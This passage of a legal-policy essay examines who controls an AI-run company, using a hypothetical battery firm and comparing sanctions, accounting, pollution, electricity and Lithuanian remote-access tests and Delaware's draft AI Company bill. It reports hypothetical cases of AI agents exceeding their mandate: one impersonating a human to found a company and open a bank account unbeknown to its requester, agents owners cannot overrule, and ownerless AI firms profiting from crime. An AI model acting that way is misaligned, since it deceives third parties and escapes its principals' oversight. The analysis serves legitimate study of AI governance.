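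In another of Knobel's examples, someone asks an agent to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to test the design by selling the shoes, so it impersonates a human, sets up a company and opens a bank account. The person who asked for the design may know nothing about the business. Knobel then imagines a country that lets AI agents form companies in their own right. He suggests that humanless companies may already exist without anyone checking, but he gives no example, and he calls the article exploratory.

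In his first article, he proposed adding benefit to the definition of beneficial ownership, so that anyone who gained financially from an AI-controlled company would count as a beneficial owner. Colombia already considers benefits such as a right to dividends. The idea makes sense as long as people use agents to enrich themselves, because a criminal who hides every share will usually still want the money.

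### An owner who loses interest or dies

An owner who ignores Harrow Cells is still its beneficiary. The agent might spend all the firm's profit on new equipment and pay no dividends for ten years, but the owner would keep the right to the profits and could sell the shares. The register would correctly name a person who stood to gain from the firm but had no part in running it.

The owner's death is a harder case. In England the shares would pass to the owner's executors or administrators, and then to the heirs. Meanwhile the agent could keep ordering materials, paying wages and trading electricity. Harrow Cells would have no director, in breach of the rule that requires a human one, and the register would show the dead owner until somebody reported the death. A manager would notice the death at most firms, but at Harrow Cells the agent handles the paperwork and might interpret the owner's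 silence as approval.

If the bank learned of the owner's death, it might restrict the company's account, which could halt the business within days, but someone would have to tell the bank. The heir might be a niece abroad who did not know she had inherited a battery factory. She would legally be the human beneficiary, but she would not receive or decide anything until someone found her. If the owner left no will and no close relatives, the shares would normally go to the Crown, and there might be no individual beneficiary.

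Circular ownership can leave even the heirs without shares. In Knobel's example, John sets up Company A, Company A sets up and owns Company B, and John then transfers his shares in Company A to Company B, so that each company owns the other. Knobel says John is still the person to look for, because he manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts. If John handed those jobs to an agent and died, his heirs would inherit no shares in either company. British law blocks this arrangement by voiding transfers of a company's shares to its own subsidiary, but not every country does.

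A firm therefore does not always have a human beneficiary, although assuming that it does remains a good starting point for an ordinary criminal investigation. Even when a beneficiary exists, finding that person may reveal very little about who directs the firm.

Knobel would require every company to have at least one human, preferably a resident of the country. An official or a licensed professional would confirm that the person was real when the company was formed and whenever its ownership changed. That person could be liable if no other human was involved. Knobel would also suspend remote company formation until officials could reliably detect AI-generated video. These checks would make it much harder for an agent to invent an owner, but many honest founders would have to visit a police station or bank. An agent could still hire somebody to appear in person, and the checks would not detect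 an existing owner who let an agent run a factory, because no shares would change hands.

### What the names are good for

The people who designed these registers wanted to find someone they could tax, sanction or charge, and a passive owner serves that purpose as well as an active one. Open Ownership's *Leveraging information about ownership networks to improve taxation* describes a tax authority that wrote to people who had recently stopped being listed as beneficial owners and had declared little or no income. The authority told them they might owe tax on the sale of their shares and gave them a chance to correct their returns. Ownership information can also help an authority collect a foreign company's tax debt. The authority can use the information in both ways without knowing who set the company's prices.

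The same is true of much sanctions work, although sanctions law has its own tests of control. A government that wants to freeze a sanctioned person's wealth needs to know which companies belong to that person, even if an agent makes all their decisions. Trusts make this harder, and Courthouse News Service quotes Knobel on how people can abuse the "ownerless limbo" of trusts to escape sanctions. This is a good reason to trace the people behind the ten trusts at Harrow Cells, even if none of them has ever seen the factory.

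Investigators evidently value the information. In September the FACT Coalition (2026), an American group that campaigns for financial transparency, reported that law-enforcement groups had joined senators from both parties in condemning the new exemption. The coalition itself takes part in the dispute, but police would have little reason to defend the database if they didn't find it useful.

Listing AI agents in these registers would not help authorities verify identities or seize assets, because an agent has no passport or savings. The owner of Harrow Cells has both, as well as the legal right to replace the agent. A tax demand might also prompt the owner to check what the agent has been doing, perhaps for the first time in years.

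## Which laws decide who controls a firm by looking at who actually decides?

Directors' duties and ownership registers both start from a formal position, such as a seat on the board or a block of shares, and look further only when that position may conceal someone else's control. Some other laws start from what people do, because lawmakers wrote them for problems that rules about formal ownership could not solve. For example, a sanctioned oligarch can give his shares to a friend and still run the company, and a trader who owns no power stations may be able to keep several of them off the market. Five of these laws, on sanctions, company accounts, pollution, electricity prices and national security, come closer than company law to describing who directs a firm, though each defines control differently.

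### Sanctions

The UK government freezes the money and property of people and organisations on its sanctions lists. The freeze extends to any company that a listed person owns or controls, so banks and customers have to work out who controls the companies they deal with. The Court of Appeal's *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023) sets out the test in the Russia regulations. A listed person, P, meets the test by holding more than half the shares or votes, or the right to appoint or remove most of the board. P also meets it if it is reasonable to expect that P could, if P chose to, get the company's affairs "conducted in accordance with P's wishes" in most cases or in significant respects, "by whatever means".

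The wishes test closely resembles the test for an owner who never intervenes, which is whether operations would change if the owner wanted them to. English judges have had to decide how much evidence they need to answer such a hypothetical question.

In Mints, two Russian banks sued four people for about $850 million. One of the banks, National Bank Trust, was not on the sanctions list, but the Russian central bank owned 99 per cent of it, and both President Putin and the central bank's governor were on the list. The defendants argued that Putin and the governor controlled National Bank Trust, but the trial judge disagreed. She treated the wishes test as a backstop to the shareholding test and excluded power that comes from political office, because otherwise Putin might count as controlling every company in Russia.

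The Court of Appeal thought the lower court judge had added words to the regulation. It accepted a barrister's description of the controller as whoever "calls the shots", and said that if this produced absurd results, ministers and Parliament should change the wording. These remarks did not bind other courts, because the defendants had already lost on other grounds. In guidance quoted in Comsure's *Sanctions Mints 2 Russian banks Mr Putin and the question of control*, the government then denied that Putin controls the whole Russian economy just by being president. Anyone claiming that he controls a private company needs evidence about that company.

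Later judges have also wanted evidence of control. In *Litasco v Der Mond* (2023), an oil trader sued its customers for money due under a contract, and they replied that the trader was controlled by Putin or by Vagit Alekperov, a shareholder and former director. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK sanctions framework* reports that the evidence of Alekperov's control was too weak to justify a trial and that the customers had not proved that Putin controlled the trader at the time. Haynes Boone's *Control by a designated person under UK sanctions legislation* notes that the bank in Mints belonged almost entirely to a Russian public body, which Putin controlled in practice.

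The fullest analysis came in *Hellard v OJSC Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (2024). Trustees were handling the bankruptcy of Anatoly Motylev, a Russian living in London. According to Morgan Lewis' *Control for UK sanctions addressed in Hellard case* (2024), they had received claims for £741 million, including claims from four Russian creditors. They asked the High Court whether sanctions allowed these creditors to take part. The judge distinguished four kinds of control, each of which could exist at Harrow Cells:

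| Kind of control | Example at Harrow Cells |
|---|---|
| A legal right to control the firm now | The owner, who holds all the shares |
| Decisive influence in practice now | A previous owner who kept the password and still writes the agent's instructions |
| A legal means of gaining control later | A lender with an option to buy 60 per cent of the shares |
| A practical means of gaining control later | A supplier that could send an update changing how the agent decides |

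The court told the trustees to treat the creditors as free from sanctions unless new evidence appeared, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *High Court highlights four distinct categories of control* (2024). Hill Dickinson's *Further clarification on meaning of ownership or control by a designated person* (2024) concludes from the ruling that control "must be current and demonstrable". That requirement makes the case against the supplier the weakest of the four. But a supplier that can already send updates has more than a vague prospect of influence, so a judge might decide that it has the necessary means today.

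The law remains uncertain. Skadden's *Control under the UK's sanctions* (2024) describes the control test as "in a state of flux", and the Treasury can fine a company that misjudges control even if it had no idea it was breaking the rules. In the High Court's *Thomas and others v PJSC National Bank Trust* (2025), trustees in other bankruptcies were worried about paying the bank in *Mints*, and the judge returned to the Court of Appeal's remarks about the bank.

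If the government put the previous owner of Harrow Cells on the list, a working password and a log of instructions that the agent had obeyed would be good evidence of control. The agent makes the decisions in the ordinary sense, but only a person can be P, the controller. The definition of "person" is wider than usual and includes "any organisation and any association or combination of persons", but all of these are made up of people.

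The wishes test could in principle show that an owner had lost control. If the owner of Harrow Cells wanted to change how the factory ran and could not get the agent to do it, the owner would fail that test. But the owner would still pass the shareholding test, and passing one is enough, so a court would not need to find out what happened when the owner gave an order.

### Company accounts

IFRS 10 is an accounting standard that companies follow in most countries outside the United States. It determines when one company must add another's assets, debts and profits to its own accounts. The International Accounting Standards Board issued it in 2011, after a financial crisis in which banks had kept risky investment vehicles off their books by owning few or none of the shares. Under IFRS 10, an investor controls a business only if it has all of the following:

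- power, meaning existing rights that let it direct the *relevant activities*, which are the ones that most affect the business's returns;
- exposure or rights to returns that vary with how well the business does;
- the ability to use the power to change those returns.

An investor can have power without using it. At Harrow Cells, the agent directs the buying of materials, the setting of production and the trading of the grid battery, which would all be relevant activities. But it receives no part of the profit, so it does not have control.

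The standard calls a decision-maker who mainly acts for somebody else's benefit an *agent*, a term accountants used long before it was applied to software. It treats the agent's decisions as those of the *principal*, the party the agent acts for, because people read a company's accounts to learn what the company stands to gain or lose. A fund manager might decide how to invest $10 billion of other people's savings for a flat fee. If the manager's company listed that money among its own assets, readers would think the company was far richer than it was, and a crash in the fund would look like a disaster for the company even if it had lost only some fees.

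The standard's own examples show how much the stake matters. A fund manager earns a fixed fee of 1 per cent of the fund's assets and 20 per cent of any profit above a certain level, and the investors can dismiss the manager only for breaking the contract. A manager who also owns 2 per cent of the fund is an agent, while one who owns 20 per cent is a principal and must include the fund in its accounts, even though both make the same decisions. Out of an extra $100 of profit above that level, the first manager receives a $20 fee and 2 per cent of the remaining $80, or $21.60 in total, and the second receives $36.

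If one party alone can dismiss a decision-maker without giving a reason, that is enough to make the decision-maker an agent. But the party must be able to use this right in practice, and the standard mentions the lack of any other manager able to do the job as a possible obstacle. An accountant could therefore ask whether anybody else could run the Harrow Cells factory.

Whether the AI agent can be replaced would make little difference. Suppose a holding company owned Harrow Cells and had to prepare group accounts. Even if the agent were impossible to replace, it would have no stake in the returns and so could not be a principal. The holding company would normally still include Harrow Cells in its accounts and be treated as making the agent's 10,000 decisions a day. The agent's supplier might be the principal instead if it took 40 per cent of the profits and had a ten-year contract that the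 owner could not end early.

Under IFRS 10, a decision-maker with no stake is more likely to be treated as acting for somebody else. This works reasonably well for people, because a manager on a flat fee gains little by running the fund badly, and anyone who secretly profited from doing so would have a stake after all. But an AI agent's training can incline it towards choices the owner would not make, even though it has no money to gain. Fama and Jensen would see a decision-maker with no stake as having an owner-manager's powers and no reason to use them well.

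### Pollution

CERCLA, the main American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, makes both the owner and the operator of a polluted site pay. The US Supreme Court defined "operator" in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a unanimous decision available on FindLaw.

A chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, had polluted its surroundings since 1957. In 1965 CPC, later renamed Bestfoods, bought the business through a wholly owned subsidiary, which it sold in 1972. The next owner went bankrupt in 1977, leaving thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste. The government expected the clean-up to cost tens of millions of dollars and sued CPC, among others. The trial judge held CPC liable as an operator, largely because it had chosen the subsidiary's board and put its own people in senior jobs there.

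The Supreme Court said the judge should have asked whether CPC had run the plant, and in particular whether it had managed, directed or conducted "operations specifically related to pollution". Owning a subsidiary, choosing its directors, checking its results, supervising its budget and setting general policies are all normal for a parent company and would not be enough. But CPC's environmental affairs director, who had no job at the subsidiary, had issued directives on how the plant should respond to regulators, and the justices sent the case back for a lower court to examine his role.

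A person can be liable as the operator of a plant without having anybody's permission to run it. In Bestfoods, the court gave the example of a saboteur who sneaks in at night and releases poisons out of malice. It also said that operating a plant includes directing what it does, as well as working the pumps and valves. Being powerful is not enough to make someone an operator, though. Alston & Bird's *Environmental & Land Use Briefing* (2020) discusses a later case in which an appeals court applied Bestfoods and held that the federal government had not operated a chromium plant during the Second World War, even though it regulated chromium production and controlled who received the metal.

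Suppose the agent at Harrow Cells decides to store used solvent in cheap tanks, and they leak. The company has to pay because it owns and operates the factory. The individual owner probably does not, because reading the monthly accounts and approving the budget is what an investor does. If the owner had chosen the tanks, the owner could be personally liable as well. Handing waste decisions to an agent might therefore reduce the owner's legal risk, which would discourage human oversight of factories.

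A stricter test would remove that incentive. Moore's *The Corporate Officer as CERCLA Operator* describes two approaches that courts had taken to company officers, one based on actual control and the other on the authority to control. As sole director, the owner of Harrow Cells has full authority and would be an operator under the second approach even without visiting the plant. But the emphasis in Bestfoods on taking part in the plant's activities fits the first approach better.

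When the agent chose the tanks, it did what the Supreme Court said an operator does. But it cannot be an operator, because the statute defines one as a "person" who operates a facility, as a later judgment in the Environmental Law Reporter notes. An investigator following Bestfoods would look for whoever made the decisions about waste, find only software, and return to the company.

### Electricity markets

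A company with many power stations can sometimes make more money by switching one off. Suppose it can sell 1,000 megawatt-hours in an hour at $50 each, for $50,000. If it holds back 50 megawatt-hours and the shortage raises the price to $60, customers pay it $57,000 for the remaining 950, and it saves some fuel too. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity in the United States, therefore checks how much capacity each seller controls before letting it charge market prices.

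The rules date mainly from Order 697, which FERC issued in 2007. Under the order's guiding principle, an entity controls a power station when it "controls the decision-making over sales of electric energy", including how and when to sell the power. FERC assumes that the owner has control unless a contract has transferred it. If another company has control, FERC counts the capacity as that company's, whoever owns it.

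Morgan Stanley and the operator of New York's grid disagreed over whether FERC should define control by formal or real authority. The bank wanted control to belong to whoever could overrule everybody else about whether a plant should run, which would usually be the owner. The grid operator wanted FERC to look at who could influence the plant's bids and output. At Harrow Cells, the owner can overrule any bid and so would have control under the bank's definition, while whatever writes the bids would have it under the grid operator's. FERC declined to make any single factor decisive and decided to consider all the circumstances of each case.

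FERC also had to decide how to treat companies that manage power stations for a fee. One of them, Alliance Power Marketing, proposed exempting managers who had little financial stake in the market and worked under the owner's supervision. IFRS 10 uses similar reasoning, but FERC did not accept that calling a manager an agent settled the matter. In an earlier case, an investment adviser had sole discretion over an electricity trader's deals and could sign its contracts. FERC held that the adviser was operating the facilities and was more than the owner's agent. By contrast, a contractor that ran and maintained a plant under the owner's direction was only an agent.

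FERC has two further rules that suit complicated firms. A seller must state who it believes controls each plant and to what extent, and ask the other companies involved to confirm this in writing. If control is still unclear, FERC may count the same capacity for more than one company. This caution could lose business for a manager wrongly treated as controlling a plant's capacity, and financial companies warned that a general presumption against managers would discourage them from offering the service. FERC's *Market-Based Rates for Wholesale Sales of Electric Energy, Capacity and Ancillary Services* (2008) affirmed the basic decisions in Order 697. Sellers must also report changes in control that add 100 megawatts or more in one market.

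If Harrow Cells were in Ohio and ran the agent itself, the 50-megawatt battery would count as the company's own, even if the owner knew nothing about the bids. FERC would see nothing unusual, especially since software has placed bids on behalf of grid batteries for years.

The result could be very different if a supplier ran the agent as a service for 40 owners, each with a 50-megawatt battery, and could choose when to sell. Each company's register would show a different owner, and none would look large enough to matter. FERC could still attribute all 2,000 megawatts to the supplier. This is an advantage over any test based on title, because one decision-maker can control a lot of capacity without buying any of it. FERC would need the management contracts, the rules for the bids and evidence of who could change them.

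### Remote access

Lithuania has gone further by regulating the ability to switch equipment on and off. Many solar and wind farms use Chinese-made control systems that the manufacturer can reach over the internet. In November 2024 the Lithuanian parliament voted 79 to 1, with six abstentions, to block such access, according to the public broadcaster LRT (2024). The energy ministry said the country had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms above the law's threshold of 100 kilowatts.

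Article 73-3 of Lithuania's electricity law denies companies from countries on a national list of threats any access that would let them remotely change the output of a solar farm, wind farm or battery, or turn it on or off (Vaičiūnas, *Lithuanian Parliament bans remote access of companies from China*). Grid operators must refuse to connect equipment that does not comply. Vaičiūnas works for a trade group of European solar manufacturers, which would benefit if other countries copied the law, but other reports describe its contents in the same way. pv magazine's *Lithuania bans remote Chinese access to solar, wind, storage devices* (2024) reported that new sites had to comply from May 2025 and existing ones by May 2026.

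The evidence is technical: who has an account, what commands that account can send and where the connection leads. Nobody has to prove that a manufacturer has misused its access or intends to. The law applies equally to a battery owned by a Lithuanian pensioner and one owned by a foreign fund, because ownership is not part of the test.

The restriction is also fairly narrow. pv Europe's *Lithuania rising cyber attacks test resilience energy networks* reports that Lithuania gave up the idea of banning Chinese equipment altogether and acknowledged that its low price was one reason it was so common. Companies can still sell and install it. pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* adds that the law covers only access by the manufacturer "without involving a third party", so a local technician could install the manufacturer's updates. That is a useful safeguard if the technician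 understands the updates. A technician who approves everything would provide little protection, as with the tired programmers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

The Lithuanian government's *Lietuvos Respublikos elektros energetikos įstatymo Nr. VIII-1881* (2026), a draft bill dated 10 June, would amend Article 73-3 and would also require grid operators to take the article's requirements into account when they connect new storage.

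The battery at Harrow Cells is 500 times larger than the threshold. If the company were in Lithuania and a Chinese supplier ran its agent from Shanghai, the arrangement would be illegal even if the agent had always behaved perfectly. If Harrow Cells downloaded a Chinese model and ran it on its own computers, the law would probably allow it because the developer would have no remote access, even though the same model could make the same decisions about the battery. An American supplier could run the agent from California without breaking this law. These results make sense given the Lithuanian parliament's worry about hostile governments, but they depend on where the people behind the agent are.

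An inspector who listed every account that can switch the battery would still find the one the agent uses. The other four tests would not normally produce such a list.

### Comparing the tests

| Test | What counts as control | Who can be the controller | Is potential control enough? | Would applying it reveal an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK sanctions | A majority holding, or the ability to have the firm run as one wishes | A person or organisation on the list | Yes, if the means exist now; doubtful for future influence | No |
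| IFRS 10 | Power over the main activities, with a stake in the returns | An investor | Yes, if the rights are usable | No; its decisions count as the owner's |
| US hazardous-waste law | Directing a site's operations related to pollution | Any person or company, even a trespasser | Probably not | No; its decisions count as the company's |
| US electricity regulation | Discretion over how and when to sell power | One or more companies or other entities | Yes, if it could affect what reaches the market | Only if an outside supplier runs it |
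| Lithuania's Article 73-3 | Remote access that can change output or switch equipment | A company from a listed country | Yes | Perhaps, as an account with access |

Together, the tests contain most of what a concept of control would need to describe Harrow Cells. Bestfoods and Order 697 define control by what somebody does more than by a title or a contract's label. An operator can run the waste tanks directly, without working through the board as a shadow director must.

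Bestfoods, Order 697 and Article 73-3 also apply to one site at a time, so they can show that an owner directs one asset but not another, which a single verdict on the whole company would not. IFRS 10 and the sanctions test better describe the company as a whole, including decisions that do not belong to any one existing asset, such as whether to build a second factory.

Potential control matters for a different reason, which is that a power can be dangerous before anyone uses it. Under Bestfoods, a supplier that could shut down all 40 batteries tomorrow, but never had, would not be operating any of them. Under Article 73-3, it would be a danger from the day it got the password, provided it came from a listed country. Looking only at potential control would also be a mistake, because the owner of Harrow Cells has almost unlimited legal power and uses very little of it. An accurate description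 should cover both actual and potential control, and allow for several controllers at once, as FERC does. For the Harrow Cells battery, the description might be that the agent decides the bids, the owner could change them within a day, and the supplier could stop them within a minute.

None of the five laws allows the first of those three entries. Each requires the controller to be a person, a company or some other body made up of people, so none can produce the finding that no human directs the firm. When software makes the decisions, a court or regulator attributes them to the nearest person or company, usually the owner. This is often the right way to decide who should pay, but a poor way to describe who is in charge. Almost all these tests would give the same result for an owner who has willingly delegated to an obedient agent and an owner who can no longer overrule the agent.

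Most of the laws impose consequences that only a person or company can bear, so adding "or AI system" to each definition would not be enough. Article 73-3 avoids this problem because its main sanction applies to the equipment, which the grid operator refuses to connect. Such a rule could apply to a battery controlled by an AI agent without anyone having to decide whether the agent was to blame.

It would be harder to decide what counts as one AI controller. People and companies have names and boundaries, but an agent could mean the underlying model, one firm's customised version of it, or a single running copy. Suppose the 40 battery owners each ran their own copy of the same model, with no supplier in charge and no contact between the copies. Counting copies would give 40 small controllers with 50 megawatts each, while counting models would give one controller with 2,000 megawatts. The second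 figure might be more useful if the copies, trained in the same way, all held back power on the same evening.

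## What would new company forms for AI-run firms change?

Sanctions law, accounting standards and the other tests of control attribute every decision to a person or an organisation, so they attribute Harrow Cells' decisions to its owner. Some lawmakers and scholars want to create a new kind of company that an AI agent may openly run. Others have argued for more than a decade that American law already allows a company with no human in charge.

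### A company with no members

An American limited liability company, or LLC, has *members* where a corporation has shareholders. Its operating agreement, a private contract, can arrange the running of the business in almost any way the members like. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that someone could use this freedom to hand a company over to a computer program:

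1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers money or property to the company.
4. The person resigns, and nobody takes their place.

The company would own the property, the program would control the company, and nobody would own the company. One obstacle is a model statute, adopted by a number of states, under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replied that an operating agreement can change this rule, because it is not on the statute's list of rules that an agreement cannot change.

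Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the idea further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He expected companies with no human controller to do best at crime, where having nobody to imprison is an advantage. He also doubted that governments could stop them, because states compete for registrations, a company can move to a more lenient place, and American states often don't know who controls the companies they register.

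Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019) that the scheme would fail in court. An operating agreement is an agreement of the members, so it is hard to see how it survives once the last member has gone. Judges also dislike reading a statute in a way its drafters plainly never intended, and the 90 days seem meant for finding a new member. Government Technology reports that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. In Bayern's scheme, though, a human starts the LLC.

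Scherer probably has the better legal argument, but a court can only reject the scheme if somebody brings a case. A program could keep trading on day 91 if no one told the bank or the suppliers that the company had dissolved. In one variant, two LLCs are each other's only member, much like the circular ownership Knobel describes. Neither is ever without a member, so the 90-day rule doesn't apply.

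### State bans

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Utah's law also denies it to plants, bodies of water and astronomical objects. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, counts at least four states with such bans and notes that they offer little protection, because an AI-run firm can be an ordinary company. Harrow Cells, for example, is already a legal person, so its agent can order cathode powder in the company's name without being one itself.

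An Ohio bill, House Bill 469, went further. As introduced in September 2025, it proposed to bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. The ban on serving as a manager does address who directs a firm, but the agent at Harrow Cells holds no post, so a court would have to decide whether software that does a manager's work "serves" as one. If the court decided that it does, the ban might also apply to some narrow programs that firms have used for years.

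### Delaware's AI company

Delaware is considering the opposite approach. Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. AICs would begin in a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt a business from some state rules. A committee with ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice, would choose the participants, and each trial could last up to 24 months.

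An AIC has exactly one owner, called the member, and one manager, which is by definition an AI agent. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and pursues "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". The owner of Harrow Cells reviews 20 decisions every day, which might count as routine supervision. A court would probably ask whether the agent could work without the reviews. Even so, the less an owner supervises an agent, the more easily it fits the definition.

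In an ordinary company, human directors have formal authority even when they let someone else make the decisions. In an AIC, the agent would have both formal and real authority over the business. The operating agreement sets out the owner's rights as a member, but it cannot change the clause that puts the agent in charge. It is unclear whether requiring the owner's approval for purchases above $1 million would count as changing that clause. Membership alone does not let the owner act for the company, so the owner of Harrow Cells might not be able to sign a supply contract for it.

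The member can replace the agent, change its abilities or training, read any company record, take out profits or close the company. The agent can also decide to pay out profits. Spotlight Delaware reports that the principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, said agents could file lawsuits, but under the June text only the member can file one to enforce the company's rights.

### What the public would learn

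To form an AIC, the member files a public certificate. It must give the company's name, the member's name, the registered office, the registered agent (a local representative who accepts legal papers), a description of the business, and a statement that an AI agent manages the company. The company's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation. The certificate may contain nothing else, so a firm cannot use it to identify its AI agent.

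Suppose the owner of Harrow Cells wants to turn it into an AIC. The draft's company rules allow an individual to be a member, but only Delaware entities can apply to the sandbox, so the owner has to apply through another company, such as Harrow Holdings. Anyone could then look up Harrow Cells and find that Harrow Holdings owns it and an AI agent runs it, but not which agent, who built it, or who owns Harrow Holdings. Because FinCEN no longer collects ownership reports from American companies, there might be no federal record of that owner either. State officials would know more, since the application asks for names, a human contact and any convictions of key personnel.

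The certificate would track changes in who holds title to the firm much more closely than changes in who directs it. A sale of Harrow Cells would take effect only when an amended certificate named the new member. Replacing the agent with one from a different developer would not change the certificate, even if every purchase, shift and truck route changed the next morning. A sale of Harrow Holdings would not change the certificate either.

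Businesses that deal with the AIC would get a separate notice with the owner's name, a registration number and instructions for complaining, but the notice need not identify the agent. The draft also limits trials to transactions with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity and not an individual. On a literal reading, Harrow Cells could sell batteries to a hospital but not to a householder, and a shop like Andon Market could not serve its customers.

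### What the private records would contain

The private records would be far more useful for working out who directs the firm. The operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training. The member can change any of these without amending the agreement, as long as the summary remains correct. A summary such as "a general agent trained to manage industrial sites" could therefore remain correct even if the member replaced the model completely.

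The agent and the member must each keep a signed record of every action they take. At 10,000 decisions a day, the agent at Harrow Cells would produce about 7.3 million records in a two-year trial. If the owner signed for each of the 20 daily decisions, the owner would produce 14,600. An inspector could use the two sets to see which kinds of decisions people still made.

The member must also keep the trial's business records for at least two years after the trial ends. The draft defines these records to include everything the agent receives as input or creates as output, so they should contain any instructions a previous owner was still sending the agent. A court looking for a human behind the agent would then have much better evidence than the judge in the Cavendish case had.

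Still, unless such a log also records failed attempts, a reader cannot tell an owner who is happy with the agent's choice of supplier from one who has tried and failed to change it. Few people would have access to the log in any case. State officials could inspect the records and share them with other authorities, but anything the firm gave them would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Quinn identifies this as a concern about transparency and accountability. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the logs would contain customers' prices and suppliers' terms. The sandbox committee would have to publish a final report, but not the underlying records.

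### Switching off the agent

An applicant must swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" its agent and must describe its emergency measures, but the draft does not require a drill. The committee must decide whether the applicant's plan for monitoring and stopping the trial is good enough.

Being able to stop an agent gives less control than being able to direct it. Shutting it down would not make the grid battery keep a reserve for the local hospital, and would leave the factory and trucks without a manager.

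If that happened, the member would have to run the business and appoint another AI agent within 30 days. An owner whose last plant manager left three years ago might struggle to run it even for that long. A court may dissolve an AIC that has had no AI agent for 30 days, so an owner who wanted to return to human management permanently would probably have to move the business into an ordinary company.

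The draft prevents Bayern's memberless company because an AIC dissolves if it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot change this. One AIC also may not be the member of another, so two AICs cannot own each other. A longer ownership loop with ordinary LLCs between the AICs would satisfy the wording, but the committee could reject an application that revealed one.

### Who would pay

The draft deals fairly well with the question of what an AI-run company knew or intended. It presumes that the company knows any fact its agent has or can work out, and that the agent intends its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. In the Law Commission's example of software that learned to mislead investors, no employee knew about the false messages. In a case like that, Delaware's presumptions would make it much easier to hold an AIC responsible without finding a guilty human.

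Claimants would find it harder to recover money from the owner. An AIC's debts belong to the company alone, and if the company had adequate capital when it acted, a claimant cannot hold the owner liable just by arguing that the company was the owner's tool. The owner is liable if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let the company do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. That last exception gives an owner some reason to pay attention to what the company does, but also a reason to describe its purpose very broadly.

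Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, has called the protection too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). But an AIC must have assets greater than its liabilities plus a minimum that the secretary of state sets, and its member must add money whenever necessary to keep it adequately capitalised, a duty that creditors can enforce.

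Suppose Harrow Cells has assets of $80 million, debts of $60 million and a required minimum of $1 million. One of its trucks causes an accident, and a court awards $30 million in damages. Liabilities rise to $90 million, so the company needs more than $91 million in assets and is $11 million short. Read literally, the draft protects the member from the debt but requires it to cover the shortfall, and a court would have to reconcile the two. Even a claimant who won this point would be pursuing Harrow Holdings, which has limited liability of its own. Harrow Holdings would have had to prove that it was adequately capitalised when it applied, but its human owner would be shielded by two companies instead of one.

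The member also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. But only the member can sue on the company's behalf, so if the owner of Harrow Cells neglected it, the owner would have to bring the claim against itself. The state could still end the trial, and a receiver might pursue the owner if the company failed.

### Where the bill stands

A joint resolution opened the way to an AI sandbox in Delaware, but creating one "requires actual legislation", according to the Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (July 2025). A subcommittee was working towards a draft with help from a group that Patibanda-Sanchez had formed, according to the Delaware AI Commission's *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025* (2025). In April 2026 Governor Matt Meyer answered "On it!" when the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote online that a state should let anyone form a company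 with an AI agent and a digital currency.

Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, made the public case for the AIC in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). According to TechSpot, supporters argue that a legal identity would improve accountability by making an agent's actions traceable and giving injured people somebody to sue. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, said agents are already making deals and nobody is clearly accountable when these go wrong, according to Spotlight Delaware. He told a meeting that the investment bank Morgan Stanley already gives agents access to stock-trading platforms.

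Delaware also has a financial interest. Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez called a new type of company a "huge benefit" to the budget. That benefit would take time, since 10,000 AICs paying the proposed annual tax of $1,000 would add only $10 million. But this kind of competition for registrations is why LoPucki doubted that states would keep algorithms out of companies.

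On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Meyer for documents about the plan and warned that his inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting such projects. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, he complained of a lack of transparency. Nobody had introduced the Delaware bill by 19 November, and Spotlight Delaware expects it in 2027. The bill would need three-fifths of each house because it creates a tax. The law would expire three years after enactment unless lawmakers extended it, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said she would like to make AICs a permanent part of state law if the tests go well.

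### Companies that copy themselves

Outside Delaware, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed a new category of non-human corporation in June 2026, according to Markovic. A separate category would at least make automated firms easier to count. A government might also require each firm to have a human representative, but that person could be as passive as the retired engineer who signs papers for the ten trusts at Harrow Cells.

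Markovic's article is mainly about a paper by Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. They oppose such companies, which they call machine corporations, or M-corps. An M-corp that breaks the law faces a fine or dissolution at worst. Suppose a crime would earn $5 million and carry a 20 per cent chance of a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $2 million, so a firm run only for profit would commit the crime. A human manager would also risk prison.

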